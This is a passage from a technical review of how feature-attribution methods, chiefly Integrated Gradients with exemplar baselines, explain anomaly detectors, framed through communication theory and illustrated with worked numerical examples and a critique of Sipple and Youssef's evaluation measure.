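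Sipple and Youssef's own measure of explanation shows how hard it is to separate explaining the model from diagnosing the fault. For each anomaly, technicians choose the readings relevant to the diagnosis and divide the blame equally among them. An attribution's error is the average absolute difference, across all readings, between its shares of the blame and the technicians'. This is a reasonable test of whether an attribution will help a technician find the fault. But it measures agreement with an expert's diagnosis, whereas the attribution is supposed to explain the model. The equivalent for the X-ray would be to score the heatmap against radiologists' outline of the diseased area. A heatmap that correctly showed the network's reliance on the hospital's label would score very badly.

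## Explanation as a message sent over a channel

Sipple and Youssef borrowed a model from telecommunications to describe what passes between the algorithm and the expert. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, described the basic problem of communication as reproducing at one point a message selected at another. In his model, an information source selects a message from a set of possible messages. A transmitter turns it into a signal that suits the channel, as a telegraph turns letters into dots and dashes. Noise may change the signal on the way. A receiver reconstructs a message from the signal that arrives and passes it to the destination, the person or machine it is meant for.

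In *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon's co-author Warren Weaver (1949) distinguished three levels of problem: technical (how accurately the symbols arrive), semantic (how precisely they convey the intended meaning) and effectiveness (whether the recipient acts as the sender wanted). Suppose a technician's screen reads "heating-water valve, 74%". Communication succeeds at the technical level if 74% is the number the software calculated, at the semantic level if the technician knows what it is a percentage of, and at the effectiveness level if the technician goes to the right place. In the case of the working valve and the cool water, communication could succeed at the first two levels and the technician could still replace the valve unnecessarily.

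Shannon's mathematics covers only the technical level. In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, Weaver warns against confusing information in this sense with meaning, since a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can contain exactly the same amount of information. But Weaver (1949) added in *Scientific American* that the technical problem overlaps the other two more than one might suspect.

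### The expert as receiver

In Sipple and Youssef's version, the source is the set of devices that stream observations, the transmitter is the anomaly detector with its score and explanation, and the receiver is the expert. Their model also includes a noisy channel and a destination, but they never say what either corresponds to.

It is also unclear what the message is. In Shannon's model, the receiver reconstructs the message that the source selected. If the message is the device's observation, the expert would have to reconstruct a dozen readings from the attribution, which is impossible because many different sets of readings share the same attribution. The expert also wants to know the fault, not the readings. The fault could instead be treated as the message, with the sensors and detector together as the transmitter, but nobody designed that transmitter to keep different faults distinguishable.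 Two faults that produce the same readings also produce the same signal, so no receiver can tell them apart.

The noise could come from several sources. One is a bad sensor, like the intermittently failing temperature sensor in one of Sipple and Youssef's two test sets. But that sensor was the fault being diagnosed, so the "noise" was the information the technician needed. Another possible source is an unstable explanation method. Sipple and Youssef suspect that LIME does badly on anomalies because the detector's gradient around them can be small and noisy, but that problem arises in the transmitter, not the channel. The technician could also misread the screen.

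The choice matters because redundancy is the remedy for noise in Shannon's theory. A sender can repeat the message or add symbols that let the receiver detect and correct errors. Averaging many runs of an unstable attribution method works similarly. But if the method is wrong in the same direction every time, averaging does not remove the error.

Sipple and Youssef also merge the receiver with the destination. In Weaver's example of a conversation, the listener's ear and its nerve are the receiver and the brain is the destination. Reading an attribution off a screen is more like the work of the ear, and diagnosing the fault is the work of the brain. In between, the expert has to work out what the attribution implies about the detector, a step the diagram omits. Weaver's suggested extra box, a "semantic receiver" that decodes the message a second time to suit its audience, would fit this step.

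The most serious problem with the analogy is that the receiver may not know the code. Weaver describes the receiver as "a sort of inverse transmitter", and to invert a transmitter one has to know what it does. A telegraph operator has learned Morse code, but a technician may have no idea how the software arrived at 74%. The number would mean different things depending on whether it came from Integrated Gradients or LIME, but it would look the same on the screen.

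Finally, the diagram has traffic in one direction only. Mukhopadhyay (2018), in *A Theory of Diagnostic Interpretation in Supervised Classification*, treats interpretation as an exchange in which a known model, standing in for a radiologist, puts queries to a black box and adjusts its own rules to match the answers. Interpretability is the fraction of the initial uncertainty about the black box's decisions that the queries remove:

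interpretability = (H_before − H_after) / H_before

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. In one toy example, two models classify tiny images of four by four pixels according to which diagonal they show. Allowing for one wrong pixel, there are 34 possible images, and the models disagree on four of them. A 4 in 34 chance of disagreement amounts to about 0.52 bits of uncertainty. After the known model has asked about those four images and corrected its rules, no uncertainty remains, and interpretability is 1. (With real X-rays, there are far too many possible images to ask about.)

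In Mukhopadhyay's scheme, the two parties must share levels of abstraction. A radiologist can point out an irregular calcification to a colleague because both already agree that the picture shows a breast, which way it is facing and where its parts are. An alien radiologist who knew nothing of human anatomy would get very little from the same patch of pixels. Mukhopadhyay thinks a deep network is in the alien's position, and that people who explain it with heatmaps wrongly assume it divides up the picture as a radiologist does. If so, teaching the radiologist how the software calculates a heatmap would supply only part of the missing code.

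### How many bits an explanation is worth

The diagram does not include what the expert already knows. Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, bring it in by valuing an explanation according to how much it reduces a particular user's uncertainty about the model's prediction. Write ŷ for the prediction, e for the explanation and u for a summary of how the user understands the case. The value is the conditional mutual information

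I(e; ŷ | u) = H(ŷ | u) − H(ŷ | u, e),

which is the user's uncertainty about the prediction before the explanation minus the uncertainty that remains after it.

For example, suppose a detector flags a device exactly when its heating-water valve is more than 90% open, and this is true of half of all devices. The explanation states whether the valve is past that mark. A novice who knows nothing relevant starts with one bit of uncertainty about whether the detector will flag the device and ends with none, so the explanation conveys one bit. A colleague who knows the rule and has already looked at the valve starts with no uncertainty, so the explanation conveys no information. A third technician has hunches that match the detector's output three times out of four, whether they predict a flag or not. That leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty, which the explanation removes.

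The best explanation for a user is the one with the highest value among those simple enough to show. Jung and Nardelli work this out for a linear model with normally distributed inputs, where an explanation may mention at most s of the inputs. The best set of inputs is the one that, combined with the user's own summary, leaves the least unexplained variance in the prediction. If an explanation cuts the unexplained variance to a quarter, its value is ½ log₂ 4, or one bit. To find the best set, the software needs the user's own summaries of a sample of cases, which is a lot of work for a busy technician. Jung and Nardelli's demonstration predicts the brightness of one pixel in an aerial photograph of Helsinki from the pixels around it, and uses the average brightness of those pixels in place of a user's summary.

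The measure gives sensible answers in the valve example only because the novice was assumed to know what an open valve implies. The formula uses the true statistical relation between explanation and prediction, so using it means assuming that every user knows the code. A novice who reads "the valve is past 90%" and doesn't know whether that is good or bad has not gained a bit of information in any useful sense.

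An explanation can also score well merely by revealing the prediction. "The device was flagged because its score was low" removes all uncertainty about the prediction, so it would earn the maximum unless the designers had excluded it from the permitted explanations. The measure also concerns the prediction, which a technician who has received the alarm generally knows already. For diagnosis, one could replace ŷ with the fault and count the prediction as part of what the user knows. The attribution that pointed at the working valve would then receive a low value, at least for a technician who did not know how the valve responds to cool water.

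Zhu and Rudzicz (2023), in *Measuring Information in Text Explanations*, also measure information in bits, but their channels end at the explanation. Relevance is the information carried by the channel from the model's input to the explanation, and informativeness is the information carried by the channel from the prediction target to the explanation. They tested the measures on pairs of sentences, where the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Explanations written by ChatGPT showed a slight trade-off between relevance and informativeness, but words that people had highlighted did not. ChatGPT had received the correct label before writing each explanation, so some of the informativeness may come from repeating the label in other words.

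Zhu and Rudzicz's framework does not include a reader, but when they estimate informativeness from data, a chosen family of prediction programs acts as one. The estimate counts only the information those programs extract from the explanation, so a different family could give a different number for the same text.

### Whether the receiver can recover the model's decision

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, put the receiver at the centre. A classifier C reads a text x and assigns it a label. An explainer E picks some of the words as a message, and a "layperson" L sees the message and guesses which label C assigned. The communication success rate is the proportion of N test texts for which the guess is right:

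CSR = (number of texts for which L(E(x, C(x))) = C(x)) / N

Here "right" means that L agrees with C, even where C has misread the text.

In most of the experiments the layperson is itself a simple model, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. Treviso and Martins kept it simple because a more powerful receiver might guess well even from bad explanations. For film reviews, this receiver recovered the classifier's verdict 67% of the time from ten words chosen at random. With ten words chosen by the classifier's gradients, it succeeded 86% of the time, and with the ten words to which the classifier paid most attention, 93%. ("Attention" is a set of weights inside the classifier that determine how much each word contributes.)

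The results with random words show that a high success rate may have little to do with the explanation. In the task with pairs of sentences, the receiver always saw the second sentence in full and reached about 74% with no message. Longer messages helped only up to a point. When the explainer sent the entire text, the receiver just classified it for itself, with no information about what C had relied on.

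Treviso and Martins also tested people. Two annotators saw the selected words as a shuffled cloud for 200 texts in each task. One explainer had been trained together with the machine receiver, so that the two could settle on a way of communicating. For film reviews, it used fewer than three words on average, and the machine recovered 98.5% of the classifier's decisions, while people recovered 96.75%. For the sentence pairs, the machine recovered 93.5% and people 58%. People did better with every other method that explained the same classifier, including the gradients, with which they recovered about 66%.

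The explainer and the machine had probably worked out a private code. Treviso and Martins had tried to prevent this by barring the explainer from using very common words, which could otherwise serve as arbitrary signals, and by increasingly hiding the classifier's decision from it during training. An engineer in Shannon's position would accept the 93.5% because the engineer designs both the sender and the receiver. But nobody can retrain a technician to match an explainer in the same way, so a success rate from a machine receiver is weak evidence about people.

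The measure does not transfer easily to anomaly detection. If the system explains only the observations it has scored as anomalous, a receiver who always answers "anomalous" succeeds 100% of the time without reading the explanations. The receiver would have to identify the fault instead, and that answer can be scored only if someone knows what the fault was.

### What an explanation adds for someone who has the inputs

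According to information theory, processing a message can lose information about its source but cannot create any. Guo, Ustun and Hullman apply this idea to explanations and decisions in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025, revised 2026).

They begin with a decision problem. There is an unknown state of the world s, such as whether a patient has a disease, a set of actions a, and a utility u(a, s) for each combination. An ideal reasoner knows how often every piece of information goes with every state, updates its beliefs correctly and picks the best action. If this reasoner receives a signal V, its expected performance is

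R_V = E_v[max_a E(u(a, s) | V = v)].

Let X be the features of the case, Ŷ the model's prediction and Z the explanation. The main result is that

R_{X, Ŷ, Z} = R_{X, Ŷ}.

In other words, an ideal reasoner who has the features and the prediction performs exactly as well without the explanation.

The proof relies on the idea of garbling. One signal is a garbling of another if someone who has the second could produce the first without learning anything more about the world, as when making a blurred photocopy of an original. The statistician David Blackwell proved that a garbling is never worth more than the original, whatever the decision. The software computes Z from X and Ŷ, so anyone who has those two can produce all three, and anyone who has all three can discard Z. Each package is therefore a garbling of the other, so the two are worth the same. Guo and colleagues assume that the explanation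 has no random element, but random sampling, as in LIME, would not add value either, because the random draws contain no information about the patient.

By the same argument, the prediction is useless to an ideal reasoner who has all the model's inputs, so the theorem gives no more reason to build the model than to explain it. This reflects how demanding the ideal is, since the reasoner knows the probability of disease for every possible X-ray. No radiologist knows all these probabilities, which is why an explanation might still help one.

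The theorem also applies only when the reader has the inputs. A technician whose screen shows a score and an attribution, but not the readings, learns something new from "valve 100% open, expected 50%". Showing all the readings would convey at least as much information, but a technician with thousands of devices has no time to go through them.

Guo and colleagues describe two ways an explanation might help readers with ordinary limits. A reader who gets only a blurred impression of the features may find it easier to connect the disease with the explanation than with the raw image. Another reader may have the right beliefs but choose badly under time pressure, and use the explanation to judge whether the model's prediction is reliable enough to follow. A reader who knows nothing about how features, predictions and diseases are related cannot benefit in either way. An explanation helps this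 reader only if it directly contains information about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. This is a good argument for Sipple and Youssef's insistence on the expert's knowledge.

To find out how much help is possible, and how much people actually get, Guo and colleagues define three values:

- The theoretic value is R_X − R_∅, where R_∅ is the ideal reasoner's performance when it knows only how common each state is. It measures how much there is to gain from telling one case from another. No particular explanation appears in it.
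- The human-complementary value is R_X − R_A, where A stands for the decisions that people make without the explanation. It measures the potential gain that those decisions do not already capture.
- The behavioural value is the difference that the explanation makes to people's average performance in an experiment. It can be negative. It can also exceed the theoretic value, if people without the explanation do worse than they would by ignoring the case and going by the base rate.

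In Guo and colleagues' medical example, a physician decides whether to order an invasive biopsy. Ordering one scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and not ordering one scores 0.5 either way. The data are chest X-rays and hospital records from MIMIC, a large research database. The disease is cardiac dysfunction, which they identified from blood tests, so the biopsy is a stand-in for a burdensome procedure.

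The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what the ideal reasoner scores with the base rate alone. Guo and colleagues then compared attributions from LIME and SHAP with two examples, the most similar case with the same predicted label and the most similar case with a different one. When the ideal reasoner saw only the explanation, the examples were worth more than the attributions, but all four explanations were worth far less than the features. A physician would still have to look at the patient's X-ray to get the full benefit.

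The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, and the explanations alone accounted for little of it. Guo and colleagues simulated the "human" decisions in this calculation by applying a rule to findings from radiology reports. Since the two values are almost the same, the ideal reasoner can have learned hardly anything from the rule's decisions beyond the base rate. Real physicians might do much better.

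The ceiling is also approximate. With one patient per image, the ideal reasoner would memorize the answers, so Guo and colleagues grouped similar cases into clusters. A physician who sees the image may have information that the cluster leaves out, and so could in principle exceed the ceiling. The example includes no figure for behavioural value, which would require a trial with clinicians.

Two earlier experiments did involve people. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value. Heatmaps that highlighted important words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, similar examples by 8, and heatmaps that highlighted random words by 7. The margins of error overlap, so much of the benefit may have had nothing to do with which words were highlighted. Perhaps the coloured words made people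 read more carefully, but these results are not enough to establish that.

In the other experiment, participants judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. Most of the explanations added almost no information to what people's own decisions already reflected, and the measured effects ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. Guo and colleagues point out that a researcher could have predicted this by first collecting decisions without explanations. Such predictions are probably the most practical use of their framework, because they can save researchers from running a trial that is unlikely to show a benefit.

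Their last example is an audit of whether a language model's training data included toxic comments. The explanations list features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the first one's internal activity into parts that are easier to describe. Three features brought the ideal reasoner close to its maximum. The reader was another language model, Qwen3-14B, which gained nothing from one feature, 2 percentage points from three and 4 points from five. Most of the available information therefore reached the reader but went unused. In Weaver's terms, the failure came after the technical level, so preparing the reader better would be a more obvious remedy than adding features.

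### Choosing a message for a listener

The explanations in Guo and colleagues' theorem come from a program that has no information beyond the case and the model. The theorem does not apply when the explainer knows something the listener does not, as someone explaining why a house burned down often does. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, build a theory of explanation around this kind of conversation. They assume that an answer beginning with "because" communicates a cause, and they evaluate it by what it does for the listener.

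In one of their examples, Bob notices that Alice is tanned and asks why. "I was just in Rome", she answers. Suppose Bob knows that she would tan if she visited a salon or if she was in Rome while it was sunny. Her tan is consistent with five combinations of three facts: whether she was in Rome, whether it was sunny there and whether she visited a salon. Her trip was a cause of the tan in only two of these combinations, and Rome was sunny in both. Bob therefore learns that Rome was sunny, although Alice didn't mention the weather. If he already knew that it had rained in Rome all week, the same answer would leave him as puzzled as before.

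The formal theory has three agents. A literal listener rules out the situations in which the answer is false and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. A speaker anticipates this and tends to choose the answer that will lead the listener to the best action, after allowing for the effort of saying and understanding it. A pragmatic listener then interprets the answer by asking why the speaker chose it. The goodness of an explanation is how much hearing it increases the pragmatic listener's expected reward.

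A second example shows that two answers can be equally informative but not equally useful. A house with a thatched roof has burned down during a drought. Bob, whose own roof is thatched, wants to know whether to replace it. The fire might have required only the thatch, only the drought, either one, or both. In fact it required both. "Because the roof was thatched" rules out the drought alone, and "because there was a drought" rules out the thatch alone. If Bob began by thinking all four possibilities equally likely, each answer eliminates a quarter of the probability. But only the answer about the roof bears directly on his decision.

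Replacing the roof is worth 0 to Bob. Keeping it is worth 1 if the drought alone was responsible and −1 otherwise. If all the possibilities start out equally likely, keeping it has an expected value of −0.5, so a perfectly rational Bob would replace the roof even without Alice's answer. Her answer helps only if Bob sometimes makes mistakes. The answer about thatch makes the right choice more obvious by lowering the expected value of keeping the roof to −1, whereas the answer about drought raises it to −1/3.

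Alice's answer can affect Bob's decision more if he starts with different beliefs. Suppose he is 70% sure that the drought alone was responsible and gives each of the other possibilities 10%. Without an answer, he will keep his roof. He will still keep it if Alice mentions the drought, but he will replace it if she mentions the thatch. So a perfectly rational listener can benefit too, as long as the speaker knows something the listener doesn't.

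When Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot the week before, he asks Alice why Charlie is cross. She says it is because Bob was late. Bob already knew that his lateness was a cause, but he can now infer that the birthday was not, because Alice would have mentioned it. A technician may treat an attribution in the same way and reason that the system would have pointed to the water supply if the supply were to blame. Unlike Alice, Integrated Gradients divides the score among the readings without any information about who will see the result or what they have to decide, and a cause may be missing from the result only because no sensor measured it.

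Designers could supply some of what is missing. If they know that the technician must choose between visiting the office and the boiler room, they can select or word the explanation to help with that choice. Zhong calls this sense-giving, and in Harding and colleagues' theory, most of an explanation's quality comes from it.

### Whether an explainer communicates at all

Keenan and Sokol (2023), in *Mind the Gap!*, reject the idea that communication carries a message from sender to receiver. They draw on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that communication consists of information, utterance and understanding. For an explainer, the information is the selected facts about the model's operation, and the utterance is the form in which they appear, such as a chart or a sentence. Understanding occurs when an observer distinguishes the information from the utterance. On this view, each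 observer produces its own information from what it observes, according to its own criteria, rather than receiving it from another party.

A program can select information and put it into a form, but according to Keenan and Sokol it cannot understand, so it can only "simulate" communication. The exchange is also one-sided, because neither the model nor the explainer can revise its output when a physician finds an explanation inadequate. The communication then ends unless the designers have provided a way to continue. Keenan and Sokol connect this with an experiment in which participants felt they had too little information to trust that an explanation was fair.

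The claim about simulation is weaker than it sounds, because it follows from Luhmann's definitions and Keenan and Sokol do not test it. In Luhmann's theory, only social systems such as medicine and law communicate, and individual people do not. This excludes a physician as well as a program, even though the physician can understand. The practical complaint that users cannot clear up a misunderstanding if they cannot ask a further question can be made without the theory. Software that answers "why this reading and not that one?" would address much of that complaint, whether or not it understands the question.

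Keenan and Sokol's more useful point is that a physician reads a prediction within the routines of a hospital, which determine what counts as relevant, who may act on it and how others will review the decision. Two physicians could understand a heatmap equally well and use it differently because one works in an emergency department and the other in a screening programme. Shannon's diagram shows a single destination and omits the institution around it. Keenan and Sokol therefore advise designers to find out how an organisation already makes and checks a decision before choosing what an explanation should contain.

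## How the algorithm produces an explanation

Sipple and Youssef calculate an attribution in five steps. They choose a set of normal observations, choose a measure of distance, find the normal observation nearest to the anomaly, choose a path between the two, and divide the change in score along that path among the readings. The last step uses Integrated Gradients, an existing method from 2017. Most of what they added concerns the baseline, the normal observation that the software compares with the anomaly.

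### The detector and its examples of normal

The method needs a detector with a gradient, so that the software can calculate how quickly the score changes as each reading changes. Sipple and Youssef used the design that Sipple had published in 2020. Since nobody had a full set of labelled faults, Sipple's training program generated artificial anomalies. It labelled every recorded observation 1, scattered random points evenly through a box slightly larger than the range of the data, and labelled those points 0. A neural network then learned to tell the two groups apart. Some of the labels are wrong, because a few recorded observations are faults and a few random points look normal. But when there are many readings, a random combination of values rarely resembles a working device.

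Sipple also trained random forests, which are large collections of decision trees, in the same way. On data from climate-control devices, they did slightly better than the neural network, with an AUC of 95% against 93%. (AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random normal observation higher than a random anomaly.) But a random forest's score changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and Integrated Gradients can't be used to explain it.

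The software chooses baselines from the training observations that score above 1 − ε, where ε is a small tolerance. A random sample of these would mostly come from the devices' most common operating modes. If a heating unit spends most of the week in an energy-saving mode, the sample might contain very few observations from working hours. The software therefore groups the high-scoring observations into clusters and takes up to n at random from each. Sipple and Youssef recommend DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense regions of any shape without requiring the number of regions in advance. In an illustration with 36 air-volume devices and ε set to 0.1, the clustered sample was less than half the size of a random sample and covered the normal region much better. They judged the coverage from scatter plots and did not test whether the clustered sample led to better attributions.

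They call the chosen observations exemplars, after the psychological theory that people classify a new object by comparing it with examples they remember. For each anomaly, the software picks the nearest exemplar, using either straight-line distance or city-block distance, which adds up the differences reading by reading. In both cases it first puts all the readings on a common scale, then counts a given distance the same in every direction. This is a considerable simplification. Sipple's data on heating devices included the hour and the day of the week, so the nearest exemplar might come from a different time of day. If the software attributes an anomaly to the hour, that means the other readings would have been normal at some other time, which is worth knowing but isn't something a technician can repair.

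The algorithm chooses the nearest exemplar because it gives the simplest explanation. If a thermostat misbehaves in energy-saving mode, the technician wants to know what would make it normal in that mode, not how it differs from a thermostat in an occupied office. The average of all normal observations would be a poor substitute because it may lie between the modes, in a state that no device ever occupies. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) makes a similar point about averages in high-dimensional data, and adds that an explicit baseline makes clear what question is being asked. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) applies much the same principle to microscope slides, taking the baselines for a slide with a tumour from slides without one.

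### Adding up the gradient

Let x be the anomaly and x′ the baseline. The share of blame for reading d is

B_d(x, x′) = (x′_d − x_d) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x + α(x′ − x))/∂x_d dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x + α(x′ − x) moves in a straight line from the anomaly to the baseline, and all the readings change together. The derivative measures how fast the score would rise at each point if only reading d increased. The integral averages this over the whole path, and the factor in front multiplies the average by how far reading d moves from the anomaly to the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues designed the method for inputs with a high score, such as a photograph that a network confidently recognizes, and baselines with a score near 0. In anomaly detection, the input has the low score and the baseline has the high one.

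Suppose a device has two readings, scaled so that normal operation is at (0, 0), and the detector is F = exp(−(x₁² + x₂²)). The score is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 in every direction. At the anomaly (2, 1), it is exp(−5), or about 0.007. On the straight path to (0, 0), the derivative averages about −0.397 for the first reading and −0.199 for the second. The first reading has to move by −2 and the second by −1, so

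- B₁ ≈ −2 × −0.397 ≈ 0.795
- B₂ ≈ −1 × −0.199 ≈ 0.199

The blame for the two readings adds up to about 0.993, which is F(0, 0) − F(2, 1). The first reading receives four times as much blame as the second because it is twice as far from normal and its average derivative is also twice as large.

A method that used only the gradient at the anomaly, (2, 1), would account for only about 7% of the difference that needs explaining. The score is almost flat there, since it is already close to 0 and can hardly fall further, so multiplying the gradient by the distances gives just 0.054 and 0.013. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by using the gradients along the whole path, including the region where the score climbs.

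The software approximates the integral with a sum over many small steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the exact value, and advised developers to check that the shares add up to the difference in score. Sipple used 2,000 steps in one demonstration.

### The four requirements

Sipple and Youssef chose Integrated Gradients because, of the methods they considered, only this one met all four of their requirements:

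- Contrastive: the explanation compares the anomaly with a normal observation.
- Conservative: the shares add up to F(x′) − F(x).
- Sensitive: a reading that affects the score receives some share, and a reading that has no effect receives none.
- Proportional: a reading with more influence on the score along the path receives a larger share.

The proportionality requirement does little to support the choice of Integrated Gradients. Sipple and Youssef define a reading's influence as the overall rate of change of the score along the path, which is the formula for Integrated Gradients. They remark in their proof that the result follows "trivially". Any method that ranks the readings differently fails the requirement by definition.

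The contrastive requirement rules out LIME and the usual form of SHAP. But other researchers have adapted SHAP to use chosen baselines, as Sipple and Youssef acknowledge. With a single baseline, SHAP resets the readings to their normal values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effects. The result is contrastive, conservative and sensitive. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where this averaging method differs from Integrated Gradients. If the function is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the averaging method splits it equally between x₁ and x₂. They consider the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective".

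They also argued that Integrated Gradients was the only method of its kind to satisfy certain axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original claims, and proves that four other sets of axioms do single out the method within a class of attribution methods. The mathematical case for Integrated Gradients is therefore respectable, but it depends on which axioms one accepts and doesn't determine which baseline to use.

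Integrated Gradients can also violate the definition of an attribution, which requires every share to lie between 0 and 1. A share can be negative because moving a reading towards its normal value may lower the score for part of the way. Sundararajan and colleagues saw this in a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina, where the interior of a lesion received a negative attribution and its edge a positive one.

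### How much depends on the path and the baseline

Sipple and Youssef accept a city-block path as well as a straight one. A city-block path changes one reading at a time, so someone has to decide the order. In the two-reading example, the order reverses the result:

| Path from (2, 1) to (0, 0) | Share of reading 1 | Share of reading 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.795 | 0.199 |
| Reset reading 1, then reading 2 | 0.361 | 0.632 |
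| Reset reading 2, then reading 1 | 0.982 | 0.012 |
| Average of the two orders (SHAP with this baseline) | 0.671 | 0.322 |

Each row adds up to about 0.993, so checking the total cannot reveal a poor choice of path. A technician who first checks the reading with the largest share of the total would start in a different place depending on an arbitrary order. The straight line is the better default because it at least gives equal shares to interchangeable readings.

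Sipple and Youssef offer a theorem about baselines. If two baselines are equally far from the anomaly and have the same score, the difference between their attributions shrinks to zero as the baselines approach each other. Sipple and Youssef conclude that a few exemplars can represent each mode. The theorem is true, but it doesn't establish how close the baselines must be. They also count two attributions as equivalent only if both lead the expert to the same diagnosis, while the theorem shows only that the attributions become numerically similar. For example, a technician who investigates any reading with more than half the blame would investigate one with 51% but not one with 49%.

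The theorem does not apply to baselines from different modes. In Sipple and Youssef's illustration, an anomaly is equally far from two modes. Comparing it with one mode attributes the anomaly entirely to the first reading, and comparing it with the other attributes it entirely to the second. They regard both attributions as valid, and each does answer a sensible question. But if a broken device's readings drift slightly, the explanation could switch from one to the other, and the technician might think a new fault had appeared.

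*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) evaluated Integrated Gradients on 500 photographs with three baselines. On a common test where higher is better, the method scored 0.16 with a black image, 0.27 with an image of average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the photograph. These scores do not establish that blurring is best, because tests of this kind usually replace pixels, and the tester has to decide what to replace them with. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that this decision can determine which attribution method scores best, even when the model is linear.

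The path may also run through regions where the model's behaviour is arbitrary. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a straight line from an all-zero baseline can begin outside the range of the training data, where nothing has constrained the gradients. Sipple's detector is partly protected because its training data includes random points throughout the whole box, but with a dozen readings these points are spread very thinly.

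One remedy is to average over many baselines. *FRInGe* (2026) describes Expected Gradients, which does this with baselines drawn from the data. The result then depends less on any one baseline, but drawing baselines from every mode brings back the comparisons with distant modes that Sipple and Youssef wanted to avoid.

The method in *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) also averages over many baselines, but it adds a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. It attributes an outlier to the part of each variable that the variable's causes in the graph do not explain. In simulated networks with one to three planted causes, its ranking of the likely causes scored 85 out of 100 on average, compared with 42 for ranking the variables by how unusual each one was by itself. An older causal method, which like SHAP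 is based on Shapley values, did equally well in a simulation of delays at an online shop. These methods come closer to finding the root cause because someone has supplied the graph, which contains much of the knowledge that Sipple and Youssef expect from the expert.

Idé and Abe (2023), who cite Sipple and Youssef's paper, raise a more basic objection in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*. They consider models that predict a quantity, such as a building's energy use from the weather, and call an observation anomalous if the actual value is far from the prediction. Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME explain the prediction. They would give the same attribution whether the building had used the expected amount of energy or twice as much, so they cannot explain the gap. This objection does not affect Sipple and Youssef's detector, because its output measures how normal the observation is. Idé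 and Abe's other objection, that a valid baseline is hard to choose, applies to it. Their alternative, which needs no baseline, calculates how much each input would have to be corrected to make the observation as likely as possible.

### Two faults and three methods

Sipple and Youssef tested their method on two real faults. In an air-volume device with 12 readings, the temperature sensor was failing intermittently. During working hours, the measured airflow was far above its target, the hot-water valve stayed almost fully open, and the room was too cold. The data include 406 anomalous observations from this fault. In a small aircraft with 16 readings, the fuel pump partly failed in flight, and the fuel pressure rose from its usual 50–80 pounds per square inch to 80–120. The data include 448 anomalous observations from this failure. The detectors were good, with AUCs of 0.99 for the air-volume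 device and 0.94 for the aircraft.

In symbols, if β is the technicians' label, which splits the blame equally among the relevant readings, the attribution error for an observation with D readings is

error = (|B₁ − β₁| + … + |B_D − β_D|) / D

The average errors, in percent and with standard deviations, were:

| | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-volume device | 7.5 ± 2.8 | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 13.8 ± 0.1 |
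| Aircraft | 6.0 ± 1.9 | 7.4 ± 2.8 | 12.8 ± 0.2 |

Integrated Gradients had the lowest error in both cases, and the differences were statistically significant. But each set of observations follows a single fault, and successive observations of a failing pump resemble one another. The significance test assumes that the hundreds of observations are independent, but they amount to only two pieces of evidence about which method works best on faults in general.

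The comparison also mixes the effect of the method with that of the baseline. Integrated Gradients used the carefully chosen normal observation as its baseline, while Sipple and Youssef describe SHAP and LIME as having no contrastive baseline. They could have separated the two effects by giving SHAP the same baseline.

### Scoring an empty explanation

The formula makes almost any error look small, including these. An explanation that assigns no blame to anything has a total difference of exactly 1 from the technicians' label, so its error is 1/12, or 8.3%, for the air-volume device, and 1/16, or 6.3%, for the aircraft. Sipple and Youssef do not give these figures, which follow from the formula, assuming that the detectors used all 12 and 16 of the stated readings. Integrated Gradients beat this empty explanation by less than one percentage point in both tests, and SHAP and LIME did worse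 than it.

The attributions were more useful than their error scores suggest. If the shares of blame are positive and add up to 1, as they roughly should for a clear anomaly, misplaced blame is counted twice, once at the reading that should have received it and once at the reading that did. An average error of 7.5% across 12 readings then means that 45% of the blame was misplaced and 55% was placed correctly. For the aircraft, 52% was placed correctly. The problem is mainly with the measure, because it gives almost the same score to an empty attribution as to one that places about half the blame correctly, which is clearly more useful to a technician.

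On the same assumption, SHAP assigned about 21% of the blame to the right readings for the air-volume device and 41% for the aircraft. For the air-volume device, spreading the blame evenly over all 12 readings would have done about as well, assigning 17% to the right readings if the technicians had chosen two and 25% if they had chosen three.

LIME's average error for the aircraft was 12.8%, which is higher than Sipple and Youssef's definition allows. The definition requires every share to lie between 0 and 1 and the total to be at most 1, so the largest possible error with 16 readings is 2/16, or 12.5%. Either LIME's shares didn't meet the definition, for instance because some were negative, or the calculation differed from the one in the paper.

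The measure also penalizes attributions for being uneven. The technicians found it impractical to say how much each relevant reading mattered, so the labels divide the blame equally among those readings. If a device has 12 readings and the two relevant ones receive the 0.795 and 0.199 of the earlier example, the error is 5.0%, even though all the blame is on the right readings. It would be easy to also report the share of the blame on relevant readings, how often the top reading was relevant, and the score of an empty explanation. Such comparisons matter because few measures come with a clear threshold for a good explanation, as Dembinsky and colleagues found in their review.

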